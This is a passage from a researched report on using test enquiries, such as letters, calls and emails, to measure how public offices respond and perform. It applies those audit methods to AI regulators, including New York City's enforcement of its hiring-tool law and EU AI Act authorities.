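- **Gender.** Chinese cities answered men 6.1 points more often than women, and American cities answered women 3.9 points more often than men. In Germany the difference could be chance.
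- **Business.** Chinese cities were 8.9 points less likely to answer someone planning a recycling plant than someone planning to make construction materials. The gaps in the other two countries were about half that size or smaller, and could be chance.

These patterns suggest that officials act on their own attitudes as well as on orders. In the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, Chinese respondents were the most likely of the three nations to say that men make better business executives, and the least likely to say that immigrants harm their country's development. Köhler and colleagues also looked for signs of pressure from superiors. In China, the response rate was 4.3 percentage points higher just before a national congress than just after it. Superiors decide on mayors' promotions around the time of the congress. In Germany and the United States, cities with higher voter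 turnout did not answer more letters, as they might have if mayors were pressing their staff to please voters.

Larger and richer Chinese cities also replied more often, perhaps because they can afford more staff and better systems. City size and wealth were not randomly assigned, which complicates the comparison between countries. The average Chinese city in the sample had 430,000 inhabitants, against 57,000 in Germany and 65,000 in the United States. Köhler and colleagues did not expect that difference to matter much for a routine enquiry, but their result suggests that it might. China's good results may be partly due to the size of its cities, but we cannot tell from these figures how much. An auditor comparing Germany's AI authority with Malta's would face the same problem.

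### What a name signals

Offices answer DeShawn Jackson less often, but race may not be the reason, because names also signal class and age. An official may guess from a distinctively black name that the sender is poor, and expect a poor sender to need more help or to be less likely to complain if ignored. Einstein and Glick point out that parents hardly used the name DeShawn before 1970, whereas Jake has been used for more than a century. So Butler and Broockman may have compared a young black man with a white man of uncertain age.

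One of two ways to deal with this is to test the names beforehand, as White and colleagues did on an online panel. More than 96% of respondents assigned the intended ethnicity, and the Latino and white names suggested similar ages and levels of education. A test can also reveal a problem that researchers cannot remove. In the 2020 repeat of the housing experiment, more than a third of the panel took Joe Garcia and Michael Hernandez for immigrants, although the researchers had chosen English first names to avoid that.

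Giulietti and colleagues instead stated the sender's class. Six weeks after the first emails, they wrote to every office again, with each sender signing as a real estate agent. If guesses about poverty had caused the earlier gap, the signature should have narrowed it. Across both waves, comparing each office with itself, emails from black-sounding names were still 3.2 percentage points less likely to get a reply. The researchers concluded that prejudice was an important cause.

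The test is weaker than it looks because any official who deleted the message on seeing the name "Tyrone Washington" never learned that the sender sold houses. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry in Exposure* warns about this flaw.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. Someone designing a remedy needs to know whether officials are reacting to race, class or age. But Butler and Broockman argue that the treatment is unfair to the person whose email was ignored, whatever the cause.

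### Unequal variance

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more technical objection in the 1990s, when they examined audits of employers. It applies to public offices too. Suppose an official replies whenever a message seems worth answering, and that this depends on the text, which is the same for everybody, plus whatever the official guesses about the sender. Suppose also that the guesses are equally favourable on average for two groups of senders but vary more for one of them. If the guesses follow a bell curve, then

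response rate = Φ(m / s)

where m is how far the text alone lies above the official's threshold for replying, s is the spread of the guesses, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Suppose s is 1 for one group and 1.5 for the other. For an easy question with m = 0.5, offices answer 69% of the first group and 63% of the second. The audit shows a six-point gap even though officials think equally well of both groups on average. For a tedious question with m = −0.5, the rates become 31% and 37%, so the same officials appear to favour the second group. Unequal variance can therefore create a gap where average opinions are equal, and it can reverse or hide a real gap.

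David Neumark, another economist, replied in 2012 that researchers can estimate the spread if they also randomly vary something else that matters equally to officials whoever the sender is. If a clearer question raises m from 0.5 to 1, the first group's response rate rises from 69% to 84%, and the second group's from 63% to 75%. On the bell-curve scale, these are increases of 0.5 and 0.33. Their ratio, 1.5, is the ratio of the two spreads, and the researcher can use it to work out that m was the same for both groups. With only one such feature, a researcher can't check the assumption that it matters equally for both groups. With several, a researcher can at least check whether they all imply the same ratio.

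The objection is weaker for some of these audits than for others. When m is zero, the response rate is 50% whatever the spread, so the closer the rates are to 50%, the smaller this kind of error can be. A difference in spread could produce Butler and Broockman's gap only if officials' guesses about DeShawn Jackson varied twice as widely as their guesses about Jake Mueller. Giulietti and colleagues found higher response rates, and a spread only about 23% wider, which is plausible, could produce their overall gap. Neumark's method could in principle have used their two types of question, but the type of question changed the response rate by only two percentage points, too little to estimate the ratio of the spreads.

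The sheriffs, by contrast, answered roughly 53% of messages from white-sounding names and 46% from black-sounding ones. A difference in spread alone cannot put one group's reply rate above 50% and the other's below it, so on this model the gap reflects a real difference in how sheriffs regard the two groups.

### How many offices answer at all

About 30% of the American local offices that Giulietti and colleagues contacted never answered a question about opening hours or paperwork. Over a quarter of election officials did not answer a question that could be fully answered with "no". Nearly two-thirds of German cities ignored a request for a web link. None of these inquiries required expertise, and most of the offices had published the address the researchers used.

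These response rates vary too much to establish a normal rate for public offices that could be used to judge an AI authority. German offices produced the two highest rates in Costa's collection, 78% and 79%, while German cities answered Köhler and colleagues half as often. American local offices answered 70% of the emails about schools and libraries and 23% of the letters about factories. Even the same message to the same kind of office got different response rates at different times. Housing agencies answered about 41% of Einstein and Glick's emails within a day, but about 13% in the 2020 repeat, during the pandemic.

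Reply rates have varied less across audits of Chinese local governments. Two earlier audits there, both using online forums, got replies to 32% and 43% of their requests, and Köhler and colleagues found 36%, but that is still an 11-point range. A fairer benchmark for an AI authority would be another regulator in the same country, such as the data protection authority, sent an equally difficult question in the same weeks.

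An office's response rate also depends on who the auditor claims to be. In Köhler and colleagues' experiment, American cities answered about 31% of local senders and about 15% of those representing a Chinese firm, so the same cities would look about twice as responsive to an auditor posing as a local. A researcher who writes under her own name to all 27 national contact points for the AI Act faces a similar problem, because she is a foreigner to 26 of them. Officials may well treat someone from another member state better than German cities treated the representative of a Chinese firm. But if they are even a few percentage points less likely to answer her than one of their own citizens, her own country's authority will look more responsive than it is compared with the others.

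## Can test enquiries measure how well an office works?

An office's response rate shows little about whether its replies were useful. A few researchers and government auditors have used test enquiries to measure how well offices perform. Their designs differ mostly in how the testers knew what a good response would be, and in what they could observe besides the response.

### Letters to streets that do not exist

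For *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (Chong, La Porta and colleagues, 2014), four economists posted 1,590 letters from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to people who did not exist. In the winter of 2010–11 they sent ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of its five largest cities. The city and postcode were real, but the business and street were invented, with streets named after Nobel laureates in economics and famous composers. If the street had been real, a postman might have given the letter to whoever lived there, and the economists could not have told that apart from throwing it away.

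All the countries had signed a postal convention that requires them to return such a letter within a month of its arrival, so the right response was the same everywhere. Because the sender's country pays for the return, a poor country could not blame the cost for failing to return a letter. Postal workers also could not ask for a bribe, since the sender was in New Hampshire.

Of all the letters posted, 35% came back within 90 days and 59% by February 2012, a year after the last posting. The economists counted every missing letter as if it had come back on the last day, which gave an average of 228 days. The letters that did come back took roughly 100 days on average. El Salvador, the fastest country outside the United States, averaged 39 days. Rich countries returned 85% of their letters and the poorest group 32%. Germany, Norway and Japan returned all ten, but so did Algeria and Barbados.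 Sixteen countries, including Russia, Nigeria and Panama, returned none.

Whether lost letters are a sign of bad government is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is meant to measure. A sensible government might have better uses for its postal workers than sending back foreigners' mistakes. If so, well-run countries would return fewer letters. Chong and colleagues compared the share of letters returned with other ratings of the same countries and found the opposite. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.)

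| Other measure of the country | Correlation with share of letters returned |
|---|---|
| Citizens' voice and government accountability | 0.64 |
| Burden of red tape | −0.63 |
| Low corruption | 0.58 |
| Quality of the bureaucracy | 0.56 |
| Quality of infrastructure | 0.44 |
| Teacher absence as an obstacle to schooling | −0.26 |

Rich countries tend to do well on all of these measures, but Chong and colleagues report that, on nearly every one, better governments returned more letters than others in countries with the same income. The correlations are moderate. The correlation with bureaucratic quality is 0.56, which means the letters account for about a third of its variation. Two other economists found that countries with good letter scores also have airlines that use their aircraft efficiently, whether the airlines are state-owned or private. Chong and colleagues count that as support.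 It could also mean that the letters reflect how well organisations in a country run in general, which would make them a weaker guide to one public office.

The letters helped separate resources from management. The number of letter boxes per employee and the quality of the postcode database explained about 30% of the variation in output per postal worker. At a given level of equipment, countries that hired officials on merit returned more letters to the sender, while higher public-sector pay made no clear difference. This fits Fukuyama's point that resources do not determine how well an office works, though none of these features was randomly assigned.

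The country scores in Chong and colleagues' *Measures of mail efficiency* (2014) are relevant to anyone hoping to rank European AI authorities. Of today's 27 EU members, ten returned all ten letters, ten returned nine, four returned eight and three returned seven. If all 27 post offices returned 90% of such letters in the long run, chance alone would produce about nine countries with ten letters, ten with nine, five with eight and two with fewer, which is close to the actual result. The share of letters returned separates Norway from Nigeria, but it does not show that Denmark's post office (ten letters) was better than Austria's (eight).

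The EU states did differ in speed. Within 90 days, the Czech Republic and Luxembourg had returned all ten letters and Poland had returned one, a gap far too wide to be due to chance. When nearly every office eventually does what the auditor asks, only a stricter test, such as this deadline, can distinguish between them.

### Questions with known answers

An office can return a letter without knowing anything about the subject, but an oversight authority has to answer questions. To mark its replies right or wrong, an auditor needs a known-answer enquiry, meaning a test enquiry whose correct answer is fixed in advance. White and colleagues came close to this with their voter ID question, but their markers often disagreed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, avoided much of that problem by agreeing the answers with the agency under test.

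GAO ran two such tests in 2004 on Medicare, the public health insurance programme that then covered about 41 million Americans. GAO's *Medicare* (2004), published in December, describes the test of 1-800-MEDICARE, the help line for patients and their families. Staff drafted 20 questions on the topics callers raised most often and worked out the answers from Medicare's website. The agency in charge confirmed the answers and provided the scripts that its operators were supposed to read from. GAO then picked six questions and asked each one 70 times in July 2004, at times of day that matched the usual pattern of calls.

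The July report, also called *Medicare* (2004), describes the other test, which concerned the 34 call centres that answered doctors, hospitals and other providers who bill Medicare. GAO collected 18 frequently asked questions from the call centres' own websites and let the agency object to any it thought unfair. The agency objected to three, one of them because it was the subject of a lawsuit. GAO chose four of the remaining 15, such as how to bill for two operations on the same patient on the same day, and asked each one 75 times. Experts at the agency then checked GAO's marking.

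| | Patients' help line | Providers' call centres |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 420 | 300 |
| Correct and complete | 61% | 4% |
| Partly correct or incomplete | Marked as wrong | 42% |
| Wrong | 29% | 54% |
| No answer | 10% | None |

Only 12 of the 300 answers to providers were correct and complete. The two tests used different questions and different call centres, so the 57-point gap can't be attributed to difficulty alone. But most of the providers' centres also served patients, and usually the same operators took both kinds of call. The main difference seems to have been that operators could type in a keyword and read out a script for patients' questions, but had no such scripts for providers' questions. When GAO asked about services delivered by therapy students, operators referred callers to 13 different sources, 12 of which were wrong or lacked part of the answer. The 13th listed the exact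 question but gave only part of the answer there, with the rest spread over other pages.

The phone system also sent each call to the next free operator, regardless of who knew the subject. GAO recommended routing the difficult questions to specialists. These made up perhaps 500,000 of the more than 21 million provider enquiries a year. An auditor who sampled typical calls would have come across a difficult question only about once in 40 calls, and could have concluded that the centres were working well.

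Accuracy also varied widely on the patients' help line. Operators were right 81% of the time when asked whether someone with private top-up insurance could have a drug discount card, and 76% of the time when asked which card was cheapest for a given list of drugs. They were right only 20% of the time when asked whether a woman with three sources of income qualified for a $600 credit. Some kinds of income did not count, but these were listed in a second script that most operators never opened. One operator, asked about powered wheelchairs, misunderstood a requirement for adequate "trunk" (upper body) strength and told the caller that Medicare required enough room in the boot of the car.

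The same help line in the same month thus scored 81% or 20%, depending on the question. Its 61% is the average of the six questions GAO chose, and a different six would have given a different score. The figure is still useful, because GAO chose questions that real callers often asked and the agency had accepted the answers beforehand. But it cannot be compared with a score from a different list of questions. GAO repeated the exercise in 2006 with five questions about a new drug benefit, each asked 100 times. Operators answered 67% of the 500 calls completely and accurately, according to Government Executive's *GAO critical of Medicare's information on drug benefit* (2006). California Healthline's *Drug Benefit Help Line Offers Inadequate Answers* notes that quality again varied widely between questions. The rise from 61% to 67% therefore does not show that the help line improved.

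Officials disputed both results. In 2004 the agency complained that GAO had marked incomplete answers as inaccurate. GAO replied that its criteria required only the minimum detail needed to avoid misleading a caller. The White House (2006) objected that the test callers were not Medicare patients, so they had no identification numbers to give when operators asked for them, as they would ask any caller. That objection has some force where the right answer depends on the caller's own record, but much less where the answer is the same for everybody, as with the rule that Medicare does not pay for routine eye tests. Someone testing an AI authority would have the same difficulty with a complaint about a named company's software, since an official may reasonably ask which product it was and what happened. A question about what the law requires of any employer would avoid that problem.

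### Checking the test against the office's records

Medicare's own accuracy figures were far better than GAO's. A contractor scored four calls per operator each month, and in one month it reported that about 94% of answers were accurate. In the same month, a separate study for the agency tested the help line with questions about the drug card and the new drug benefit, and got accurate answers only 39% to 69% of the time. The two figures cover different mixes of questions, but the contractor could also pass a call in which the operator gave some correct information without answering the question. It also did not break down its scores by question, so it could not have noticed that operators nearly always failed to answer one common question correctly.

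In New York, official records and test calls disagreed in the other direction. Between December 2024 and June 2025, auditors from the state comptroller's office tested the state's domestic violence hotline, which a private contractor runs, with 25 calls, 20 text messages and 20 web messages. Five of the calls (20%) never reached a person, and Newsday reports that the callers heard continuous beeping. The auditors then reviewed 60 days of call logs and counted 170 failures among 2,814 calls, which The Post-Journal's *Comptroller raises issues domestic violence hotline* (2026) gives as 6%.

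The gap between 20% and 6% mostly reflects the small sample of 25 calls. One more or one fewer failure would have moved the result by four points, and five failures in 25 are compatible with a long-run failure rate anywhere between about 7% and 41%. Even so, if the line dropped 6% of calls at random, a tester would see five or more failures in 25 calls less than 2% of the time. One possible explanation is that the failures came in clusters, and several test calls fell during the same fault, perhaps one that lasted an afternoon. Calls made close together give less information about the failure rate than the same number made on different days.

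The log is clearly the better source for the failure rate. Six per cent also means nearly three lost calls a day, on a line for people who may not be able to ring twice. The tests added the caller's experience and covered things that a list of connected and unconnected calls leaves out. Three of the 20 texts got no answer, and six more took longer than the 30 seconds the contract allows. Of 20 messages in languages other than English, five came back mistranslated or not translated at all. A text in Chinese got a reply in Japanese, and one in Urdu got a reply in Arabic.

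The agency accepted most of the findings. Both the contractor and state officials now test the hotline, and the agency's plan for the contract sets more detailed targets for response times and translation. Few outside researchers could have done this audit, because it relied on the auditors' legal right to see the logs. A university team that wrote to an AI authority would have its own 25 results and nothing to compare them with, unless the authority agreed to share its records or a freedom of information law required it to. State auditors have also tried test enquiries on the complaint line for New York City's law on AI hiring tools.

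### Written rules and actual conduct

A shell company does no real business and exists mainly to own things. It becomes useful to criminals when nobody can trace the person behind it. Over 180 countries have committed to an international standard that requires authorities to be able to find that person. In practice, this depends on the firms that set up companies for customers, which are supposed to ask who the customer is and keep proof.

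In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for customers ask for proof of identity. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, asking to set up a company and which identity documents they would have to provide. No government had published a list of the firms, so the researchers compiled one by searching the web country by country. They varied the customers' profiles at random. Some customers came from low-risk countries, some came from countries known for corruption and said they worked in government procurement, and some had possible links to terrorism.

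Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which had done much to write them. Mentioning the international rules and the penalties for breaking them in some emails made no difference. When emails offered to pay extra for an exception, fewer firms asked for certified documents.

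The emails went to private firms, so they measured a result of government supervision rather than the work of any one supervisor. Fukuyama's objection to judging governments by results applies here. Firms may ask for a passport because the regulator inspects them, or because their bank insists on it. But the regulation exists to make firms ask. Several countries that license and supervise such firms had nearly perfect records, which suggests that supervision can work, although the researchers did not assign it at random.

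The researchers had trouble interpreting silence. A firm might ignore an email because it was busy, because it never served foreigners, or because it had decided that the customer looked dangerous, as a careful firm should. Explicit refusals were about as common for high-risk customers as for low-risk ones, so the researchers inferred that quiet screening explained only a minority of the silences. Silence also complicates one of their more striking findings, that firms replying to customers with an obvious corruption risk were less likely to ask for certified documents than firms replying to ordinary customers. Fewer firms replied to the risky customers, so the difference could be post-treatment bias, with the careful firms staying silent.

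The same researchers and others repeated the test in 2020–21 with more than 6,000 firms. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the conduct they observed with a database of financial secrecy and money-laundering rules in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. By 2015 even the worst-scoring countries had stricter laws than most of the best had in 1990. Conduct matched the law in one respect, since firms in the offshore centres that had come under most pressure to reform behaved better in the first round. Otherwise the relation was surprisingly weak. The world's rules on shell companies became stricter between the two rounds, yet firms' compliance did not improve and may have got worse. These results were preliminary, and the database stops five years before the second round began.

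Like the database of rules, trackers of which states have appointed AI authorities don't record conduct. A country can be among the first to name its market surveillance authority and still have companies that ignore the Act. Detecting this requires observing how the authority or the companies behave.

### Complaints that brought inspectors

China requires its largest industrial polluters, 24,620 plants that produce more than 75% of industrial emissions, to have meters that report their emissions every hour. Officials and the public can see the figures in real time. In 2019 more than a third of the plants broke a pollution limit at least once. Researchers could therefore complain about real violations and use the meters to track what happened afterwards.

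In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned plants to three groups before any violation occurred. When a plant in the control group, about a seventh of the total, broke a pollution limit, the researchers did nothing. For a plant in the private group, about five-sevenths, a volunteer complained to the local environmental bureau or the plant itself by direct message, official website or telephone. For the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau. The wording was much the same in every case. Volunteers complained about nearly 3,000 violations between May and December 2020.

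Plants that faced public complaints later committed over 60% fewer violations than the control group. The concentration of sulphur dioxide in their emissions fell by 12.2%, and that of the main water pollutant by 3.7%. Private complaints reduced violations by about 25%.

The researchers also paid a marketing firm to add "likes" and "shares" to half of the public complaints, which gave these posts about ten of each instead of fewer than one. Bureaus were 40% more likely to reply to the boosted posts, wrote replies twice as long, and were nearly 65% more likely to carry out an on-site inspection. In this case, at least, replies and inspections increased together, so counting only replies would have shown the correct direction of the effect.

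The complaints gave the bureaus no new information about the pollution, because the bureaus already had the meter readings. They also had the legal power to investigate and fine. Many of the plants could have complied at any time. On a handful of inspections that the researchers joined, nearly all the large plants had the necessary equipment but sometimes switched it off to save money. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted officials' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest over pollution. In the terms of the first section, the complaints made the bureaus more willing to act. Bureaus like those that looked weak in the control group could do more under public scrutiny.

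Officials may treat a message that only they can see quite differently from one that their critics can also see. An audit by private email will probably give a lower estimate of what officials could do than a public one, but it may well give a better estimate of what an ordinary complainant gets.

The complaints seem to have raised enforcement generally, rather than moving inspectors from other plants to the ones with complaints. To test this, the experiment opened 95% of plants to complaints in some cities and 70% in others. Plants without complaints did not pollute more in the 95% cities, and sulphur dioxide in the air was 3.5% lower there than in the 70% cities, though that difference is only weakly distinguishable from chance.

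The experiment's results are averages over the whole country, so they do not rank China's environmental bureaus. The experiment also depended on officials who fear public anger in a particular way, and ten likes might have no effect on a regulator in Dublin.

### What made these tests informative

Silence was easiest to interpret where there was a legal duty to respond. Every country had signed the postal convention, so a letter that was not returned was a failure rather than a choice. Where firms owed the customer no reply, the shell company researchers had to guess what silence meant. Complaints and requests for advice under the AI Act are closer to the shell company case, except where national law adds a duty to help enquirers, as Denmark's does.

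Testers who knew the correct answers could see failures that a response rate would have hidden. Medicare's call centres for providers responded to all 300 of GAO's calls, a higher response rate than any office in the previous section, but gave a correct and complete answer to only 12. A fixed answer is useful only if the office accepts it, so GAO's habit of showing its questions to the agency beforehand helped a great deal. An agency that has seen the questions could warn its staff, but GAO reduced this risk by choosing its final questions from a longer list.

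Outcomes beyond the office's reply were the hardest data to obtain. The New York auditors had the call logs, and Buntaine and colleagues had a meter on every chimney, but no public instrument records hour by hour whether a company's hiring software treats applicants fairly. Some breaches of AI law are still visible from outside. An auditor could find a set of unlabelled deepfakes, complain about a random half of them, and check after two months which of the full set carried a label. She would learn something about enforcement even if the authority never replied.

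## Has an AI regulator been tested with enquiries?

State auditors have sent test enquiries to at least one AI regulator, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and have also checked part of its work. The department enforces the city's Local Law 144, which forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the results, and candidates have been notified. The department can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

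The auditors worked for the New York State Comptroller, whose office also tested the domestic violence hotline. Their report came out in December 2025 and covers the period from July 2023, when enforcement began, to June 2025.

### Twelve calls to 311

The auditors made 12 calls to 311, New York City's general line for information and complaints, to complain about automated hiring tools. Operators referred three callers to the right department, eight to the state's Department of Labor and one to the employer, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for companies. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the last caller was told to complain to the company that had allegedly broken the law.

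As with Medicare's call centres for providers, every caller got an answer, but most of the answers were wrong. The operators' mistake is understandable, since few people would guess that a consumer protection office, rather than a labour department, handles complaints about hiring.

Three out of 12 is 25%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the line's long-run success rate runs from about 5% to 57%. The calls rule out a line that works well. If operators routed three-quarters of such calls correctly, only about one in 2,500 audits of 12 calls would find three or fewer successes. But the line could still get slightly more than half of them right.

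The interval also assumes that the calls were independent. If 311 operators look subjects up in a shared directory, one missing entry could have misdirected most of the callers, and someone could add it in an afternoon.

The calls tested the 311 switchboard, not the regulator itself. They could not show what the department does with the complaints it receives, or whether its staff could tell a caller which tools the law covers. They also could not show whether 311 is unusually bad at this subject, which would require a comparison with calls about other obscure city laws.

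Complainants could have avoided 311 by going straight to the department's website, but the auditors found no explicit instructions there for complaints about hiring tools. By August 2026, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page listed the three breaches that people can report and linked to an online form. The page helps people who already know which department to look for.

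Most of the test calls were also not recorded as complaints about hiring tools. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department could not have discovered the problem from its own complaint records and never checked whether 311 was catching such complaints.

### Two complaints in two years

The department received two complaints about automated hiring tools during the whole audit period. On 26 June 2025, days before that period ended, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council that there had not been a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). In her next sentence, she promised to "continue to maintain a culture of compliance". When the audit came out, the department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

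A low count is weak evidence of compliance, because a breach has to pass through several stages before it becomes a complaint on somebody's desk:

complaints received = breaches × share noticed × share reported × share routed correctly

Suppose employers in one city break the law 10,000 times. Candidates notice 1% of the breaches and report a tenth of those, and a quarter of the reports reach the right office. In a second city, employers break the law five times, candidates notice every breach and report half, and every report arrives. Both offices can expect two or three complaints, so an office that relies on complaints cannot tell from the total whether breaches are common or rare.

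Bad routing explains only part of New York's low count. If both complaints came through 311 and real callers fared like the testers, there were probably about eight attempts, or between four and 36 using the ends of the confidence interval. Even 36 would be very few for a city of that size over two years. Fixing the phone line was worth doing, but it would probably have brought the department only a handful of extra complaints.

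More complaints are probably lost because candidates never notice the breach. A candidate learns about a hiring tool mainly from the employer's notice, so an employer that gives no notice also hides the breach from the person best placed to report it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers, finding bias audits from 18 and notices from 13.

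The students could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the department's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties. *Null Compliance* is named after this situation, in which an outsider can confirm compliance but not non-compliance. An ordinary applicant, who sees one job advert and perhaps one rejection email, knows even less than the students did.

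*Null Compliance* attributes the department's reliance on complaints to the law, which it reads as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's auditors thought the law did allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. The department blamed a lack of resources. It had also reviewed 32 companies without waiting for a complaint, so the auditors' reading of the law seems better.

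### Thirty-two published bias audits

That review let the auditors check the department's work directly. A bias audit under Local Law 144 compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 0.8 of the men's. The law requires employers to publish such ratios but sets no minimum, so a low ratio doesn't violate it. A reviewer has to look for other faults, such as an auditor with a stake in the company or a summary that applicants can't find.

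The department reviewed the 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook. The department had also not consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, although the two had an arrangement for technical help. Mayuga had told the council that her department was not an expert in AI and had received no new resources for this law.

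The 17 are potential violations, as the auditors judged them, and one company may account for several, so the figure does not show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. But the department and the auditors read the same documents, so luck or an unusual sample is unlikely to explain the gap between their findings.

Both reviews probably covered companies that were more compliant than most. The 32 came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had compiled of employers with published audits, and an employer that ignored the law entirely could not appear on such a list. The department kept no public register, so to compile such a list for *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, a team led from the ACLU, spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. By early November 2024 they had found 116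 bias audits, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Such software often includes automated screening, but some of it may fall outside the law.

In New York, a contact test and a check of the work both found failures. This is limited evidence of a link, because the calls tested 311 operators and the file check tested the department's reviewers. A common cause is plausible, since a department with no new money for a law outside its expertise might neglect both its instructions to 311 and its own reviews. But the failures could also be unrelated. If the operators had sent all 12 callers to the right place, the reviewers would still have missed just as many problems, and a researcher who had only the calls would have formed a good impression.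 Finding out whether offices that are hard to reach also tend to do poor work would take both kinds of test at many offices.

### What the department agreed to change

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, training for staff in different divisions, and a system to track each complaint from arrival to enforcement. For its reviews, it agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether companies renew their bias audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

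The department refused, perhaps only partly in some cases, to research why so few people complain, to set up procedures for finding violations without complaints, and to fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had identified, though it left open the possibility of reviewing some of them. The first refusal is the most damaging because the department depends on complaints. Better routing would raise the last factor in the chain, but the department would still know nothing about the others.

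The department has since changed in ways that could matter more than the recommendations. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner in early 2026. A November alert from another law firm, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). These changes don't show that a caller to 311 now reaches the right office.

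City legislators have also responded with a council bill, introduced in May, for a separate AI office that would run its own online complaint portal and could refer cases to other agencies (Hoodline, 2026). With one portal for every complaint about AI, people wouldn't need to know that a consumer protection department handles hiring tools. But the new office would have to pass some cases on, and the city could lose complaints at that step. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how automated hiring and other algorithmic tools affect employees, which is a different question from why they don't complain.

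In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt, who advise employers, still wrote about what would happen "if" the department carried out the recommendations. They warned companies not to assume that quiet enforcement meant low risk.

The Comptroller's office sometimes follows up on its audits. In August 2025 it published a follow-up to a separate 2023 audit of the city government's own use of AI, and Smart Cities Dive reports that the technology office had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations. At that pace, a follow-up on Local Law 144 would come out in about 2028.

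Anyone with a phone could repeat the 12 calls sooner. An improvement would be hard to attribute to chance only if operators routed at least nine of the 12 correctly.

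## Does a good reply show that an authority can oversee AI?

Suppose 311 operators sent all 12 callers to the right department next time. New Yorkers could then complain more easily, but they would not know whether the department's reviewers had got any better at spotting a faulty bias audit. It is tempting to treat a prompt and correct reply as a sign that the whole authority works. That inference needs four premises:

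1. The authority received the enquiry.
2. The reply reflects the authority's own knowledge.
3. Replying takes the same skills as overseeing AI.
4. The enquiry resembles those that real people and companies send.

Suppose an auditor asks each contact point in the EU whether an employer may use software that infers employees' emotions from webcam video during meetings. The AI Act bans this except for medical or safety reasons, so an official can answer correctly in two sentences.

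### Who answers

A reply shows that someone received the enquiry, but that person may not work at the authority. *Useful AI information for the sector*, from the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT, directs people with unanswered questions about the AI Act to the AI Act Service Desk, which the European Commission opened in October 2025. The Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025) describes the desk's staff as experts working "in close cooperation with the AI Office", which could also describe contractors. The Commission had opened a tender to outsource the desk six months earlier, according to MLex's *EU Commission opens tender for AI Act service desk* (2025). A private company's employee may therefore answer a question sent to the Belgian regulator, and the answer could be excellent even if nobody at the regulator could have written it.

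If several countries' authorities pass their questions to the same desk, an auditor who scores those countries separately is scoring the desk several times. Nobody seems to have measured how good the desk is. After the desk launched, the law firm RPC wrote in *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* that its reliability and turnaround times "remain to be tested".

Buying in expertise is not a failing in itself, and the AI Office also does it for its hardest work. In the European Commission's procurement notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the office seeks contractors to help assess the risks of general-purpose models, including cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. They would run workshops with the office and build testing tools for the Commission's private use. Contractors can supply the knowledge an authority needs when a company disputes its findings. But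 a contractor hired to answer small firms' questions may have no role in investigations, and its contract is temporary. The tender for the Service Desk ran to August 2027, with a possible extension to 2028.

### From answering to overseeing

Suppose the authority tries to enforce the ban on reading employees' emotions, and the employer replies that its software only calculates an "engagement score". To find out whether the score depends on facial expressions, officials need the vendor's documents and data, perhaps its source code, and someone who can understand them.

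The authorities have strong powers to oversee AI. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), they can access data and, under certain conditions, source code. They can also inspect business premises without notice, obtain products and take them apart, and order a company to withdraw a system from the market. An official can answer the auditor's question about webcams without using any of these powers or knowing how to use them.

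For most high-risk systems, the Act has companies check their own compliance before they sell. Much of an authority's work is therefore finding companies that have judged their own systems wrongly. This takes judgement as well as technical skill, because the law is often unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI that could not conclusively place nearly 40% of them in one of the Act's risk categories. An enquirer who asks about one of these unclear cases may prefer a careless official's definite answer to a careful official's hedged one.

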